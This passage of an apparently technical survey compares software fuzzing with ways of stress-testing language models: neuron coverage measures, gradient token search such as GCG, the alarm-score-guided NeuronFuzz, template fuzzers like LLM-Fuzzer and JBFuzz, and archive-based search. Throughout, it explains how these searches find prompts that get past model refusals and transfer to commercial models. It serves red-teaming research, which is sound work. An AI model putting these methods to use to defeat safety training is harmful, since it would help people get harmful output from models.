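With a threshold of 0.5, the first prompt covers n₁ and n₂, half the neurons. The paraphrase activates the same two, so the fuzzer discards it. The translation request activates n₂ and n₃, raising coverage to three quarters, so the fuzzer keeps it. Only n₄ is left to cover. The view's supporters want coverage to behave this way.

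The other measures give these running totals, with k = 1 and L = 0.5:

| Measure | After prompt 1 | After the paraphrase | After the translation request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Top-1 patterns | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Clusters | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer-wise covariance | 0 | 0.001 | 0.029 |

Both top-1 measures count the paraphrase as new because n₂ now exceeds n₁, although neither value changed by more than 0.2. Such swaps are hard to avoid in a deep model. If a paraphrase had a 90% chance of leaving the top neuron unchanged in each layer, independently of the others, it would leave the full pattern of a 32-layer model unchanged only about 3% of the time.

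The cluster count depends on L, whereas counting a program's branches requires no such setting. The paraphrase lies 0.22 from the first prompt, and the translation request lies 0.84 from its nearest neighbour, so any L between those values counts the translation request as new but not the paraphrase. With L = 0.2, all three prompts would count as new.

Layer-wise covariance needs no setting either, and it ranks the three prompts sensibly, but it can fall as a tester adds inputs, as Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. If two inputs give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the first two are still in the test set. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any input that fails to raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of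 the inputs. It is 100 if the larger values come first and 62.5 if the smaller ones do. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.4%. A fuzzer using this measure may therefore never count an input as new if its activations fall between known extremes, however unusual the model's response.

### Paraphrases and attacks in four language models

Zhou and colleagues tested all five measures on four language models, OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it. They could not use several of DeepGauge's other measures because those require the range of every neuron's activation over the model's full training data.

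They recorded the coverage of a pool of 1,500 ordinary questions and instructions, then added 500 prompts of one kind and measured how much the coverage grew. The added prompts were paraphrases of questions already in the pool, harmful requests stated plainly, or attack prompts. The attack prompts came from a collection that wraps plain harmful requests in templates designed to get past a refusal. Under a good measure, coverage should grow little for paraphrases, which exercise nothing new, and a lot for attacks.

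Each block of these models has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP layer, which then processes each token's vector further. The table shows the growth in the attention layers, averaged over the four models. Top-k neuron coverage uses k = 10 here, and patterns use k = 1.

| Measure | 500 paraphrases | 500 plain harmful requests | 500 attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
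| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Top-k patterns | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| Clusters | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| Layer-wise covariance | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

Attacks raised neuron coverage about five times as much as paraphrases did, as its supporters hope, and the gap appeared in all four models. Layer-wise covariance had the widest gap on average, but much of that came from OPT-125M, where attacks raised it by 109%, compared with 5% on Llama-2. Zhou and colleagues therefore prefer neuron coverage and top-k neuron coverage, which varied less between models.

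Top-k patterns failed here, as DeepGauge's results on photos had suggested they would. The 1,500 ordinary prompts produced between 1,474 and 1,500 different patterns, depending on the model. Another 500 prompts can raise a count of 1,500 by at most 33.3%, and paraphrases and attacks both came within half a percentage point of that limit, so the measure was in effect counting distinct prompts. (The lower figure for plain harmful requests is consistent with this if about 130 of the 500 were repeats.) The exception was the MLP layers of Llama-2, where the ordinary prompts produced only 533 patterns, and attacks raised the count by 91%, compared with 21% for paraphrases.

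Neuron coverage was weaker in the MLP layers, where attacks raised it by only 3.0%. Zhou and colleagues also had to set the threshold by trial and error. The models' activations differ so much in size that they used 0.1 for OPT-125M, 0.25 for Llama-2, 0.75 for Pythia and 50 for Gemma. As a result, 50% coverage in one model can't be compared with 50% in another.

They took all these measurements at the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. When the models generated ten more tokens, the gap between attacks and paraphrases shrank in the three larger models. A fuzzer could therefore score a prompt without waiting for the reply. But the useful signal reflects how the model processes the prompt, so it doesn't directly measure whether the reply is harmful.

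The attack prompts differ from ordinary questions in style as well as in effect. They are templates full of unusual instructions, which might produce unusual activations whether or not the model complies. Two of the four models, OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, had no safety training, so they had no trained refusals for an attack to bypass. Yet attacks raised neuron coverage by 24% in Pythia, more than in either of the aligned models, which makes the effect of style hard to dismiss. Zhou and colleagues noticed this and offered unusual templates and more varied outputs as possible reasons. They did not test harmless requests in the same templates, which would have helped to separate style from effect. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) later added noise controls in *Antidote or Placebo?*, and their results were much less favourable to the view that coverage carries over.

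The same doubt applies to a detector that Zhou and colleagues built from neuron coverage. They counted the active neurons in each attention layer and trained a small classifier on the counts to tell ordinary prompts from attacks. Its accuracy averaged 93.6% over three models, and it also recognised most attacks of kinds missing from its training data. The counts do carry information about the prompt, but the classifier could be recognising only what attacks typically look like. That would help a filter but not a fuzzer, which has to decide which prompt is closest to succeeding.

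### Choosing prompts by coverage

The most direct evidence for the view comes from a small search that Zhou and colleagues ran against Llama-2-7B-Chat. They started with five attack prompts as seeds, and in each of five rounds GPT-4 rewrote every seed ten times. In the coverage-guided version, the rewrite that raised neuron coverage most became the seed for the next round, while the comparison version picked a rewrite at random. Each method produced 250 prompts.

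| Successful prompts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-guided | 6 | 11 | 19 | 24 | 32 |
| Random | 2 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Zhou and colleagues do not say whether these are running totals. If they are, 13% of all the coverage-guided prompts succeeded, compared with 5% of the random ones. If each figure covers a single round of 50 prompts, the success rates in round five were 64% and 24%. Either way, coverage-guided selection had well over twice as many successes by the end, with the same number of prompts and the same model writing them.

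The first round is a reason for caution. Both methods start by rewriting seeds chosen without using coverage, so on the procedure as described, coverage cannot explain the 6 to 2 gap in that round. The gap must come from luck in the rewriting or an unreported difference between the two runs. With only five seeds, one lucky rewrite can also benefit all its descendants. Zhou and colleagues report that they repeated their key experiments more than three times and averaged the results, which would reduce the role of luck if this test was one of them. They call the test preliminary. Llama-2 dates from 2023, so the test doesn't show how a current model would respond.

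If coverage helped, it may have done so only as a rough score for how much a rewrite looks like an attack. Templates and odd instructions raise neuron coverage, so the rewrite with the largest rise may simply be the most attack-like one. A tester could get such a score more easily by asking another model. A comparison with selection by length, or by how improbable the text is, would have tested this explanation.

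*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that neuron measures favour attacks as such. Zhou's team had started from a pool of ordinary prompts, so attacks were unlike what was already there. Wei's team started from two standard lists of harmful prompts. Adding harmless prompts raised the average of the same five measures by 22% and 43%, while adding prompts that had drawn harmful replies raised it by only 10% and 13%. A fuzzer that started from harmful prompts and was guided by one of these measures would therefore tend to drift towards harmless ones.

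To fix this, they count only activity related to safety. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model, record the activations in its middle layers, and find the 64 directions in which those activations vary most. Coverage then depends on how strongly, and in what combinations, test prompts activate these directions. On the first list, harmless prompts raised the new score by less than 1%. Successful attacks raised it by 7.7%, but adding more harmful prompts raised it by 5.8%, so most of the increase had little to do with whether the attacks succeeded.

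This version of coverage loses an advantage of the original. A compiler can list a program's branches before anyone runs it, including the ones that lead to unknown bugs. Wei and colleagues derive their directions from 100 existing harmful prompts, so a kind of harm missing from those prompts may not register. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) moves further from branch coverage by replacing counts with a continuous score for each prompt, based on the activity of safety-related neurons.

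## The view that gradient search carries over, aimed at a chosen failure

Other researchers keep Angora's gradient and drop the coverage. They start from Chen and Chen's point that a neural network has a formula with a gradient that one can write down, while a program does not. Angora therefore has to estimate its gradient from extra runs. A language model is a neural network, so testers can compute its gradient by backpropagation, which developers already use in training. Training uses the gradient to change the weights while the text stays fixed, whereas a tester fixes the weights and computes how the output would respond to changes in the text.

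Twenty tokens of Qwen3.8-27B's input correspond to 102,400 numbers (20 × 5,120). Angora's method would need an extra run for each of them, while backpropagation needs only one forward pass and one backward pass through the model. A tester without the weights can't backpropagate and, as in Angora, has to estimate the gradient from repeated runs. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) says that estimating a gradient from queries alone takes hundreds to thousands of runs per example.

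Gradient search also requires a number to optimize, and a tester can always compute one from a language model's probabilities. Suppose the tester wants the reply to begin with a particular sentence, and a change to the prompt raises the probability of that sentence from one in a million to one in a thousand. The tester will almost certainly see no difference in the replies, but can see the improvement in the probabilities. Coverage was meant to detect this kind of intermediate progress. If the probabilities already show it, a tester who knows which failure to look for may not need coverage.

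### Directed fuzzing in software

Software testers sometimes make the same trade-off by using a directed fuzzer, which tries to reach a chosen place in the program. *HF-DGF* (2025) lists uses such as testing recently changed code and reproducing a crash that a user has reported. In these cases the tester knows where to look, so exploring the rest of the program wastes time.

*Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Pham and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first practical grey-box version, AFLGo, which is built on AFL. While compiling the program, AFLGo calculates how far each basic block is from the target along the program's calls and branches. After each run, it averages these distances over the blocks that ran, and it gives more mutations to inputs with smaller averages.

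AFLGo took an average of about 19 minutes to expose Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that leaks private data from memory. Katch, a directed tool that relies on a solver, failed to find it in 24 hours, though Böhme and colleagues ran it only once. AFLGo's advantage probably came more from the speed of grey-box fuzzing than from having a target. It shifts towards its target gradually, and in these experiments the shift was set to take 20 hours. After 19 minutes, it was still searching much as AFL does. The comparison with AFL is more informative. AFLGo reached its targets 3 to 11 times faster than AFL in the image library LibPNG, and 1.5 to 2 times faster in Binutils, a set of tools for compiled programs.

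AFLGo also uses coverage. It starts with an exploration phase in which, like AFL, it keeps any input that reaches new code. It does this because distance can be misleading: an input that gets close to the target may be on a path that no input can complete, while one that looks further away is on a path that leads there. *HF-DGF* still counts exploration as one of the three things that determine how well a directed fuzzer performs.

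AFLGo's distance is also coarse. *BullsEye* (2026) notes that two inputs that reach the same condition get the same score, even if one comes much closer to satisfying it, so at the four-byte check the distance helps no more than coverage does. AFLGo therefore has a fixed target but no gradient to follow at the last condition, while Angora follows a gradient but moves on to another untried branch after each success. A search on a language model can follow a gradient toward a fixed target.

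### From HotFlip to GCG

Gradient search is difficult to apply to text because text comes in whole tokens. Angora can subtract a multiple of the gradient from an integer and round the result to get another integer. The same step applied to a token's embedding usually gives a vector that matches no token. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) give this as the reason ordinary gradient descent does not apply to prompts.

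*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gets around this for a network that sorts news stories into four topics by reading them one character at a time. It uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible one-character change with one forward and one backward pass, instead of running the network separately for each change. In one story, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P moved the network from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% in "Sci/Tech". The full search, which could change up to a tenth of the characters, fooled the network on more than 90% of stories, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic.

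Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the estimate to write prompts for language models and checked it with trial runs. They had a harmless aim, which was to find out what a model had learned, such as whether it could tell a positive film review from a negative one. RoBERTa classified 85.2% of reviews correctly with a prompt they had written by hand and 91.4% with the prompt from the search. The search tried replacements at only one position in the prompt at a time.

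*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to models with safety training. Its version, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), alters a string of tokens after the user's request until the model is likely to open its reply by agreeing. The main change to the search, a small one, is that GCG draws its trial replacements from all the positions in the string instead of one. In a test of making Vicuna-7B produce chosen texts exactly, GCG succeeded on 88% of the texts and AutoPrompt on 25%. Two other gradient methods, which search among continuous vectors before settling on tokens, succeeded on none.

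### One step of the search, with a harmless target

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) used GCG to make small models answer English questions in German. The target was the sentence "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"), and the search could change 20 tokens after the question.

1. **Compute the loss.** With x for the whole input and y₁, …, yₙ for the tokens of the target sentence, the loss is

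   L(x) = −log P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

   It is zero if the model is certain to produce the sentence and grows as the sentence becomes less likely.

2. **Compute the gradient with respect to the choice of token.** One can write a token as a list with an entry for every item in the vocabulary: 1 for the token itself and 0 for all the others. This is a one-hot vector. Multiplying it by the embedding table picks out the token's embedding, so the loss depends smoothly on the entries, even though real text allows only zeros and a single 1. Backpropagation gives a slope for every entry at every position. Call the slope for token b at position i gᵢ(b).

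3. **Estimate the effect of each swap.** Replacing token a with token b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If the slopes stayed constant along the way, the loss would change by

   ΔL ≈ gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a).

This is a first-order estimate. With 20 open positions and Qwen3.8's vocabulary, there are about five million possible swaps, and one forward and one backward pass give an estimate for all of them.

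4. **Make a shortlist.** For each position, the search keeps the tokens with the lowest slopes.

5. **Run trials.** It draws a random sample of swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each altered text and computes the true loss.

6. **Keep the best.** The text with the lowest loss in the sample becomes the starting point for the next step.

The table shows an example for one position, using invented numbers. The current token is "please", each embedding has two numbers, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding is (−2, 1). The slope for a token is the dot product of its embedding and that gradient. For "German", it is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.4 × 1 = −1.4.

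| Token | Embedding | Slope | Estimated change in loss | Loss in trial run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| please (current) | (0.2, 0.1) | −0.3 | | 6.0 |
| bread | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.6 | +0.9 | no trial |
| Berlin | (0.7, −0.2) | −1.6 | −1.3 | 5.6 |
| German | (0.9, 0.4) | −1.4 | −1.1 | 4.1 |

A shortlist of two contains "Berlin" and "German". "Berlin" ranks higher in the estimate, but "German" does better in the trial runs, so the search keeps "German", which raises the probability of the target sentence from about 0.25% to 1.7%. The estimate therefore only has to get good swaps onto the shortlist, and how often it does is a question for later. Most of the computation goes into the trials. Akar's searches ran 512 of them per step for 250 steps, or 128,000 for each question.

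Akar checked whether making the sentence likely led the models to answer in German. Gemma-2-2B did so for 11 of 30 questions and Qwen3-1.7B for 25. He then replaced the sentence with a target inside the model. To build it, he averaged the difference in activations between German and English versions of the same examples, added this average to the model's activations on an ordinary question, and recorded the result. The new loss was the squared distance between a candidate text's activations and the recorded ones. With the rest of the search unchanged, Gemma answered 26 of the 30 questions in German and Qwen 29. Akar tried only one German sentence, and a better one might narrow the gap. Still, the result suggests that the choice of loss can matter as much as the search, and that a tester can target a model's internal state as well as its words.

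GCG also works better from a good starting point. Melamed and colleagues took 100 ordinary prompts, generated 100 replies to each, and used GCG to look for a different prompt that made those replies as likely as possible. They also showed GPT-4 the replies and asked it to guess the prompt. GCG's prompts beat GPT-4's guesses only 54% of the time when the search started from arbitrary tokens, but 92% of the time when it started from those guesses. The search improves its starting prompt step by step, so a good seed helps, as it does in fuzzing.

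### Set beside Angora's loop

| | Angora | Token-gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Take one untried branch | Produce one chosen output or internal state |
| Number to lower | f, from the two values that the program compares | The loss L |
| What may change | Bytes that taint tracking links to the condition | Positions that the tester leaves open |
| Gradient | Estimated, with one extra run per value | Exact, from one forward and one backward pass |
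| Move | Shift all the values at once, against the slope | Swap one token from the shortlist |
| Check | Rerun the program and read f | Run the sampled swaps and read L |
| If the search gets stuck | Jump to random values | No provision in the basic method |
| After success | Record new branches and pick another | Stop |

Supporters of this view emphasise the fourth row. The advantage is real, but exactness means something different in each column. Angora adds 1 to a value, a change the input allows, and measures its actual effect. The language model's gradient is exact for an infinitely small change, which no token swap can make, so GCG needs many trial runs at each step.

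The last row shows that GCG lacks Angora's outer loop. In Angora, that loop runs around the descent and keeps any input that reaches new code, even one that missed the branch it was aimed at. Without it, GCG discards any trial text that makes the model do something unexpected but leaves the target sentence unlikely.

The basic method also keeps only one text from each step to the next. The earlier HotFlip kept ten partly altered texts at once. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) run several short GCG searches and continue the most promising, much as a fuzzer returns to its seed corpus.

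### NeuronFuzz

*NeuronFuzz* (August 2026) comes closest to adapting a whole fuzzer to language models. Its tool has a pool of seeds, a rule for choosing among them, a way of mutating them and a signal from inside the target model. The signal is meant to replace pass-or-fail feedback on replies. A well-aligned model refuses nearly every candidate prompt, so under pass-or-fail feedback a prompt that almost works gets the same result as a hopeless one. AFL has the same problem with the four-byte check.

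A prompt in NeuronFuzz consists of a harmful request and a template, which is the text around the request. The tool changes only the template, so it can't succeed by making the request milder. Three parts of the tool guide these changes.

The first part is a score between 0 and 1 that a small classifier computes from selected activations, with a high score indicating a harmful request. On each of the five models that NeuronFuzz searched directly, plainly stated harmful requests averaged at least 0.97 and harmless ones at most 0.02. NeuronFuzz reads the score while the model processes the prompt, before the model starts its reply, and tries to lower the score.

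The second part is the gradient of the score, which shows where to change the template. NeuronFuzz looks for the positions with the largest gradient, where the score is most sensitive to the token. A masked language model, a small model trained to fill in blanks, then proposes words that fit the surrounding text. NeuronFuzz scores the resulting templates and uses those with a lower alarm more often in later rounds.

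NeuronFuzz uses the gradient differently from Angora. Angora uses taint tracking to find which bytes matter and the gradient to decide which way to change them. NeuronFuzz uses only the size of the gradient at each position, not its direction, so the gradient serves roughly the same purpose as Angora's taint tracking. GCG does use the direction, to choose replacement tokens. NeuronFuzz instead has the fill-in model propose replacements and uses the score to select among them.

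This approach depends on whether the alarm score shows how close a prompt is to succeeding. The designers put harmful requests into templates to make 4,000 prompts and compared the scores with the outcomes. On DeepSeek-R1-14B, successful prompts averaged 0.557 and failures 0.937, and successful prompts also averaged lower on the other four models. On three models, the designers sorted the prompts by score into ten groups and found that groups with lower scores had higher success rates, with rank correlations between −0.93 and −0.98. Averaging within groups removes much of the noise, so these correlations overstate how well the score ranks two individual prompts. The other two models had too few successes for this test. On GPT-OSS-20B, only about 14 of the 4,000 prompts worked.

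### What the search found, and which parts mattered

The designers tested NeuronFuzz on 21 models, 16 with text alone and the other five with images and text. On the five white-box models, it ran a separate search for each of 100 harmful questions. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method found at least one successful prompt. LLM-Fuzzer is an earlier tool that mutates templates and uses only the model's replies as feedback.

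| Model | GCG | LLM-Fuzzer | NeuronFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 19 | 93 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 91 | 97 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 28 | 49 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 48 | 96 |

Two judge models decided what counted as a success, and people settled disagreements, so the figures depend on the accuracy of those verdicts. NeuronFuzz had little room to improve on LLM-Fuzzer on the first three models. Its advantage appears on the last two, where successes are rare and pass-or-fail feedback provides the least information. It also needed only one full reply for each question it solved, compared with 180 to 304 for LLM-Fuzzer, though it was only about twice as fast.

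GCG's results show that gradient search also needs a good target. GCG aims for a reply that opens by agreeing. *NeuronFuzz* suggests that this has become a poor target, because recent models may open that way, or reason at length, and still produce nothing harmful. If so, GCG can lower its loss without bringing the reply closer to a harmful one.

The designers then removed parts of NeuronFuzz and tested it again on GPT-OSS-20B, with a larger budget than in the main experiment.

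| Feedback | Where to change the template | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm score | Positions chosen by gradient | 99% |
| Alarm score | Random positions | 21% |
| Pass or fail | Random positions | 4% |

This is the best evidence for the view that gradients carry over. The templates, the fill-in model and the number of candidates were the same in all three rows, and choosing positions by gradient raised the result from 21% to 99%. Using the score without the gradient added much less, although it beat pass-or-fail feedback. But the test covers only one model, and random choice is a weak baseline. A tester could also find sensitive positions without a gradient by blanking out one word at a time and reading the score, which takes one run per word. The experiment did not include this method, so it shows that knowing where to change the text helps, but not that finding those positions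 requires a gradient.

A separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows that the search depends heavily on the score. Computing the score from randomly chosen neurons reduced the share of questions solved from 100% to 16%. The search still had an exact gradient, but the score had little connection to the failure.

The need for white-box access is a limitation, but supporters answer that prompts often transfer from one model to another. NeuronFuzz ran a search on two open models and tried the best template on others without further changes. The template succeeded on an average of 69.6% of questions across eight models with public weights, and 44.1% across six available only through a company's interface. Among those six, the rate ranged from 17.2% on Grok-4.5 to 85.2% on Gemini-2.5-Pro. Outsiders can therefore get some of the benefit, but the gradient comes from the model they hold, which may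 differ from the one under test.

### A target in place of new states

*NeuronFuzz* cites coverage-guided fuzzing as its inspiration and calls the alarm score execution feedback. But its search only tries to lower that score and gives no reward for reaching a new state. Suppose one template produces new activations but leaves the alarm at 0.97, while another produces familiar activations and lowers it to 0.90. AFL would keep the first and discard the second, whereas NeuronFuzz would favor the second. Its rule for choosing seeds gives some turns to rarely tried templates, but it counts visits to a template, not states of the model. NeuronFuzz is therefore a directed search, closer to AFLGo than to AFL, though it lacks the initial phase in which AFLGo uses coverage to explore.

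Fioraldi and colleagues found that replacing novelty with a fitness score brought AFL no benefit, but a single score succeeded in NeuronFuzz, probably because the two tools search for different things. AFL searches for bugs that nobody has described, so no score can measure how close an input is to one. NeuronFuzz's designers could describe their target, a way past refusal, in advance, and they had thousands of examples of harmful and harmless requests to train a score on.

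The same reliance on known examples limits what the search can find. If a model fails to recognise some kind of harmful request, the alarm is low from the start, so the search has nothing to lower and nothing steers it towards such requests. It would also miss failures that don't involve refusal, such as dangerous advice in reply to an innocent question. A tester can run a directed search for every harm on a list, as the designers did with their 100 questions, but needs another source for the list.

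## The view that only the loop carries over and its signal must come from elsewhere

Some researchers think the basic loop of changing inputs, running them and keeping the promising ones is the only part of fuzzing that suits language models. They don't use activation coverage or token gradients to decide which inputs are promising, so they need another signal.

One reason is that an outsider testing a commercial model sees only its replies. Another is that gradient search often produces unreadable strings, while developers mainly want to know about prompts that people might actually write. Black-box search can also outperform gradient search when the weights are public. Hu and colleagues succeeded on 100% of HarmBench behaviours against Llama-3-8B and 78% against Llama-2-7B, compared with 44% and 32% for the gradient method GCG. GCG dates from 2023, though, so this comparison doesn't show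 whether black-box search also beats newer gradient methods such as NeuronFuzz.

### Feedback from the judge

The simplest replacement signal is the judge's verdict on each reply. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) built a fuzzer modeled on AFL that works on whole texts. It starts with a pool of 77 human-written templates from earlier attacks. In each round it picks a template, alters it, inserts a harmful question and sends the result to the target. If the judge finds the reply harmful, the new template joins the pool. They described a later version in *LLM-Fuzzer* (2024). Text-level fuzzers alter prompts in ways ranging from swapping single words for synonyms to having a language model reword, lengthen, shorten or merge whole texts.

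The judge in LLM-Fuzzer is a small classifier. Four researchers spent about three days labelling 7,700 replies by hand, and the classifier agreed with their labels on 96% of the replies held back from training.

Yu and colleagues tested the fuzzer on 100 questions for which all 77 original templates had failed. With up to 500 queries per question, it found a working template for 97 questions on GPT-3.5 and 90 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over five runs. It needed about 225 queries per question on GPT-3.5 and 345 on Llama-2.

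Feedback probably played little part in that result. The search for each question ended at its first success, so the fuzzer had only failures to learn from unless it carried something over from earlier questions. It succeeded because it altered many templates many times.

In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues made better use of the judge by trying each new template on all 100 questions and scoring it by the share of harmful replies. A template that works on three questions then ranks above one that works on none, and the fuzzer can build on it. This makes partial progress visible, much like splitting the four-byte check into four single-byte checks. However, each template takes 100 queries, so a limit of 50,000 queries allows only 500 templates.

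The table shows how useful the score was on Llama-2. It compares several rules for choosing which template to alter next and gives the share of questions on which the resulting templates worked.

| Rule for choosing the next template | Best single template | Best five templates together |
|---|---|---|
| Each in turn | 29.2% | 56.6% |
| At random | 34.3% | 55.5% |
| Standard tree search | 50.2% | 78.4% |
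| LLM-Fuzzer's rule | 57.8% | 85.0% |

The first two rules ignore the scores. Tree search treats each altered template as a child of the one it came from and favours families that have done well. LLM-Fuzzer's rule does the same but gives less credit to long lines of descent, so one family doesn't use up the budget. Using the scores this way raised the best template's success rate from 34% to 58%, which is good evidence that feedback can help a search over text.

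### JBFuzz and Lingfuzz

*JBFuzz* (Gohil, 2025) is designed for speed. Software fuzzers run thousands of inputs, and using a language model to alter or judge each one is slow. JBFuzz therefore alters templates by swapping words for synonyms, which produces 389 new templates a second, compared with 0.84 for a language model. A small classifier judges the replies from their embeddings. On a test set, it was 16 times faster than GPT-4o and slightly more accurate. With both steps faster, JBFuzz spends 94% of its running time waiting for the target to reply.

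Gohil tested JBFuzz on nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1. On average, it succeeded on 99% of questions, as judged by the classifier, and took about seven queries and one minute per question. On GPT-3.5, it needed 3.8 queries per question, compared with 225 for LLM-Fuzzer.

Little of this improvement seems to come from feedback. When JBFuzz picked templates at random, it still solved all 100 questions on GPT-3.5, though it took 624 attempts instead of the 435 it took when it favoured templates that had worked before. That gap may be partly noise, because changing the share of words that JBFuzz replaced moved the number of attempts between 380 and 639 with no clear pattern. JBFuzz also lacks an important part of AFL's loop, because it doesn't add successful altered templates to the pool. It only picks the original template more often, so useful changes can't build up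 over several rounds.

The starting templates are a more likely explanation. Gohil had a language model write new ones, assuming that developers had already trained their models to resist the well-known ones. On Gemini 2.0, 97% of the prompts JBFuzz sent succeeded. A fuzzer has almost nothing to search for if nearly every input causes a failure. The result shows how poorly the models of early 2025 coped with unfamiliar templates, but it is little help in deciding how to search a model that resists them.

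Templates also go out of date. Yu and colleagues show one that worked on a version of GPT-3.5 and failed after an update. *PAPILLON* (2024) avoids depending on old templates by starting with an empty pool. Lingfuzz, which Yuan, Luo and colleagues presented in *Red Teaming LLMs via Linguistic Aware Fuzzing* (2026), instead changes the words and sentence structure of the harmful request itself while keeping its meaning. It can repeat this on the altered versions for as long as the tester likes.

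Lingfuzz succeeded on 81.3% of the cases in JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, across three GPT-series models. Its prompts were more than three times as diverse as those of earlier tools by self-BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a set of texts has in common. Its success rate varied a fifth as much between versions of a model. For a developer who has to retest after every update, a steady supply of new prompts may matter more than a higher success rate on one version.

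Verdicts give little guidance when the target refuses nearly everything. This problem led to NeuronFuzz's alarm score, and none of these tools solves it.

### Coverage as a map of prompts

A fuzzer that keeps every successful prompt may collect many versions of the same one. Archive-based search prevents this by sorting prompts into cells and keeping only the best prompt in each. Researchers developed the usual algorithm, MAP-Elites, for other search problems, and Rainbow Teaming (2024) applied it to prompts for language models.

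The tester chooses some features of a prompt and divides their values into a grid. Each new prompt goes to the cell that matches its features. Suppose the prompt in one cell has a harm score of 0.3. A new prompt for that cell would replace it by scoring 0.6 but not by scoring 0.2. A prompt that scores only 0.1 stays if its cell was empty. The search therefore rewards both novelty, as AFL does, and a better score among similar prompts, as NeuronFuzz does. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a prompt.

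Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, sorted prompts into a grid by how indirectly each prompt makes its request and how much authority its writer claims. Each feature had 25 levels, which gave 625 cells. A language model placed each prompt on the grid, and two judge models scored the reply for ten kinds of harm. They took the highest of the ten scores as the prompt's score, and counted a cell as harmful if its highest-scoring prompt scored above 0.5.

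Every method got 15,000 queries. Two of the rival methods, PAIR and TAP, use a language model to rewrite prompts based on the target's replies. PAIR refines one prompt at a time, while TAP explores several rewrites in parallel and drops the weak ones.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: cells filled | Llama-3-8B: harmful cells | GPT-OSS-20B: cells filled | GPT-OSS-20B: harmful cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.3% | 30 | 0.8% | 3 |
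| GCG | 7.2% | 173 | 34.7% | 0 |
| TAP | 41.8% | 255 | 25.6% | 68 |
| PAIR | 61.4% | 291 | 63.2% | 73 |
| Archive | 63.0% | 370 | 36.3% | 146 |

The gap between 63% for the archive and 7% for GCG on Llama-3-8B is weak evidence. The figures in GCG's row are inconsistent, because 7.2% of the 625 cells is 45, yet the row lists 173 harmful cells. If the 173 is right, GCG filled at least 173 cells, about 28% of the grid. The grid also records only how a request is phrased, which GCG isn't designed to vary. On GPT-OSS-20B, GCG filled almost as many cells as the archive did but found nothing harmful in them.

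PAIR is a better comparison. It pursues a single goal and keeps no map, yet it came within two percentage points of the archive's coverage on Llama-3-8B. That gap is too small to mean anything. In a smaller test on other models, with three runs each, the archive's coverage had a standard deviation of 12.8 points on Mistral Large 3 and 15.0 on Llama 4 Maverick. The archive also had an advantage, since half of its mutations were designed to move a prompt along the two features that define the grid. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR covered far more than the archive.

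The archive's real advantage is that it found 27% more harmful cells than PAIR on Llama-3-8B and twice as many on GPT-OSS-20B. A tester would care more about this than about coverage, although two harmful cells may still reflect one underlying weakness.

On GPT-5-Mini, the archive reached its highest coverage, 72%, without finding a single harmful cell. Coverage is useful because it shows that the search tried many kinds of phrasing, whereas the success rate would also be zero if the search had repeated one failed prompt 15,000 times. But coverage measures only the two features on the grid. A model could resist every combination of them and still fail on requests in another language or in a long conversation.

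The percentage also depends on how finely the tester divides the grid. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026), the features are attack strategy, text encoding and text length, each with six values. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells, or 16.7%. Nobody can tell from the two percentages whether this search was less thorough than Munshi's. Activation coverage has the same problem because it depends on the thresholds used.

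### Coverage as a list of harms

The cells in these maps describe prompts, whereas Hu and colleagues' policy coverage counts the categories of harm the search has produced. Their basic method covered 9 of Llama Guard's 14 categories when run against Llama-3.1-8B.

The target was also vulnerable in four of the other five categories, but the search had been too weak to show it. Hu and colleagues found this by training the model that writes the prompts on pairs of its own earlier attempts, one successful and one not, to prefer the successful kind. The pairs came only from the nine categories it had already covered, yet coverage rose to 13 of 14. Before that training, a developer might have concluded that the target was safe in all five remaining categories.

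As coverage rose, the average number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts in a category fell from 196 to 182. When Hu and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the training pairs, the number of topics rose to 346, but coverage fell to 12 categories. A tool that optimizes for coverage alone may therefore return to the few topics that work best.

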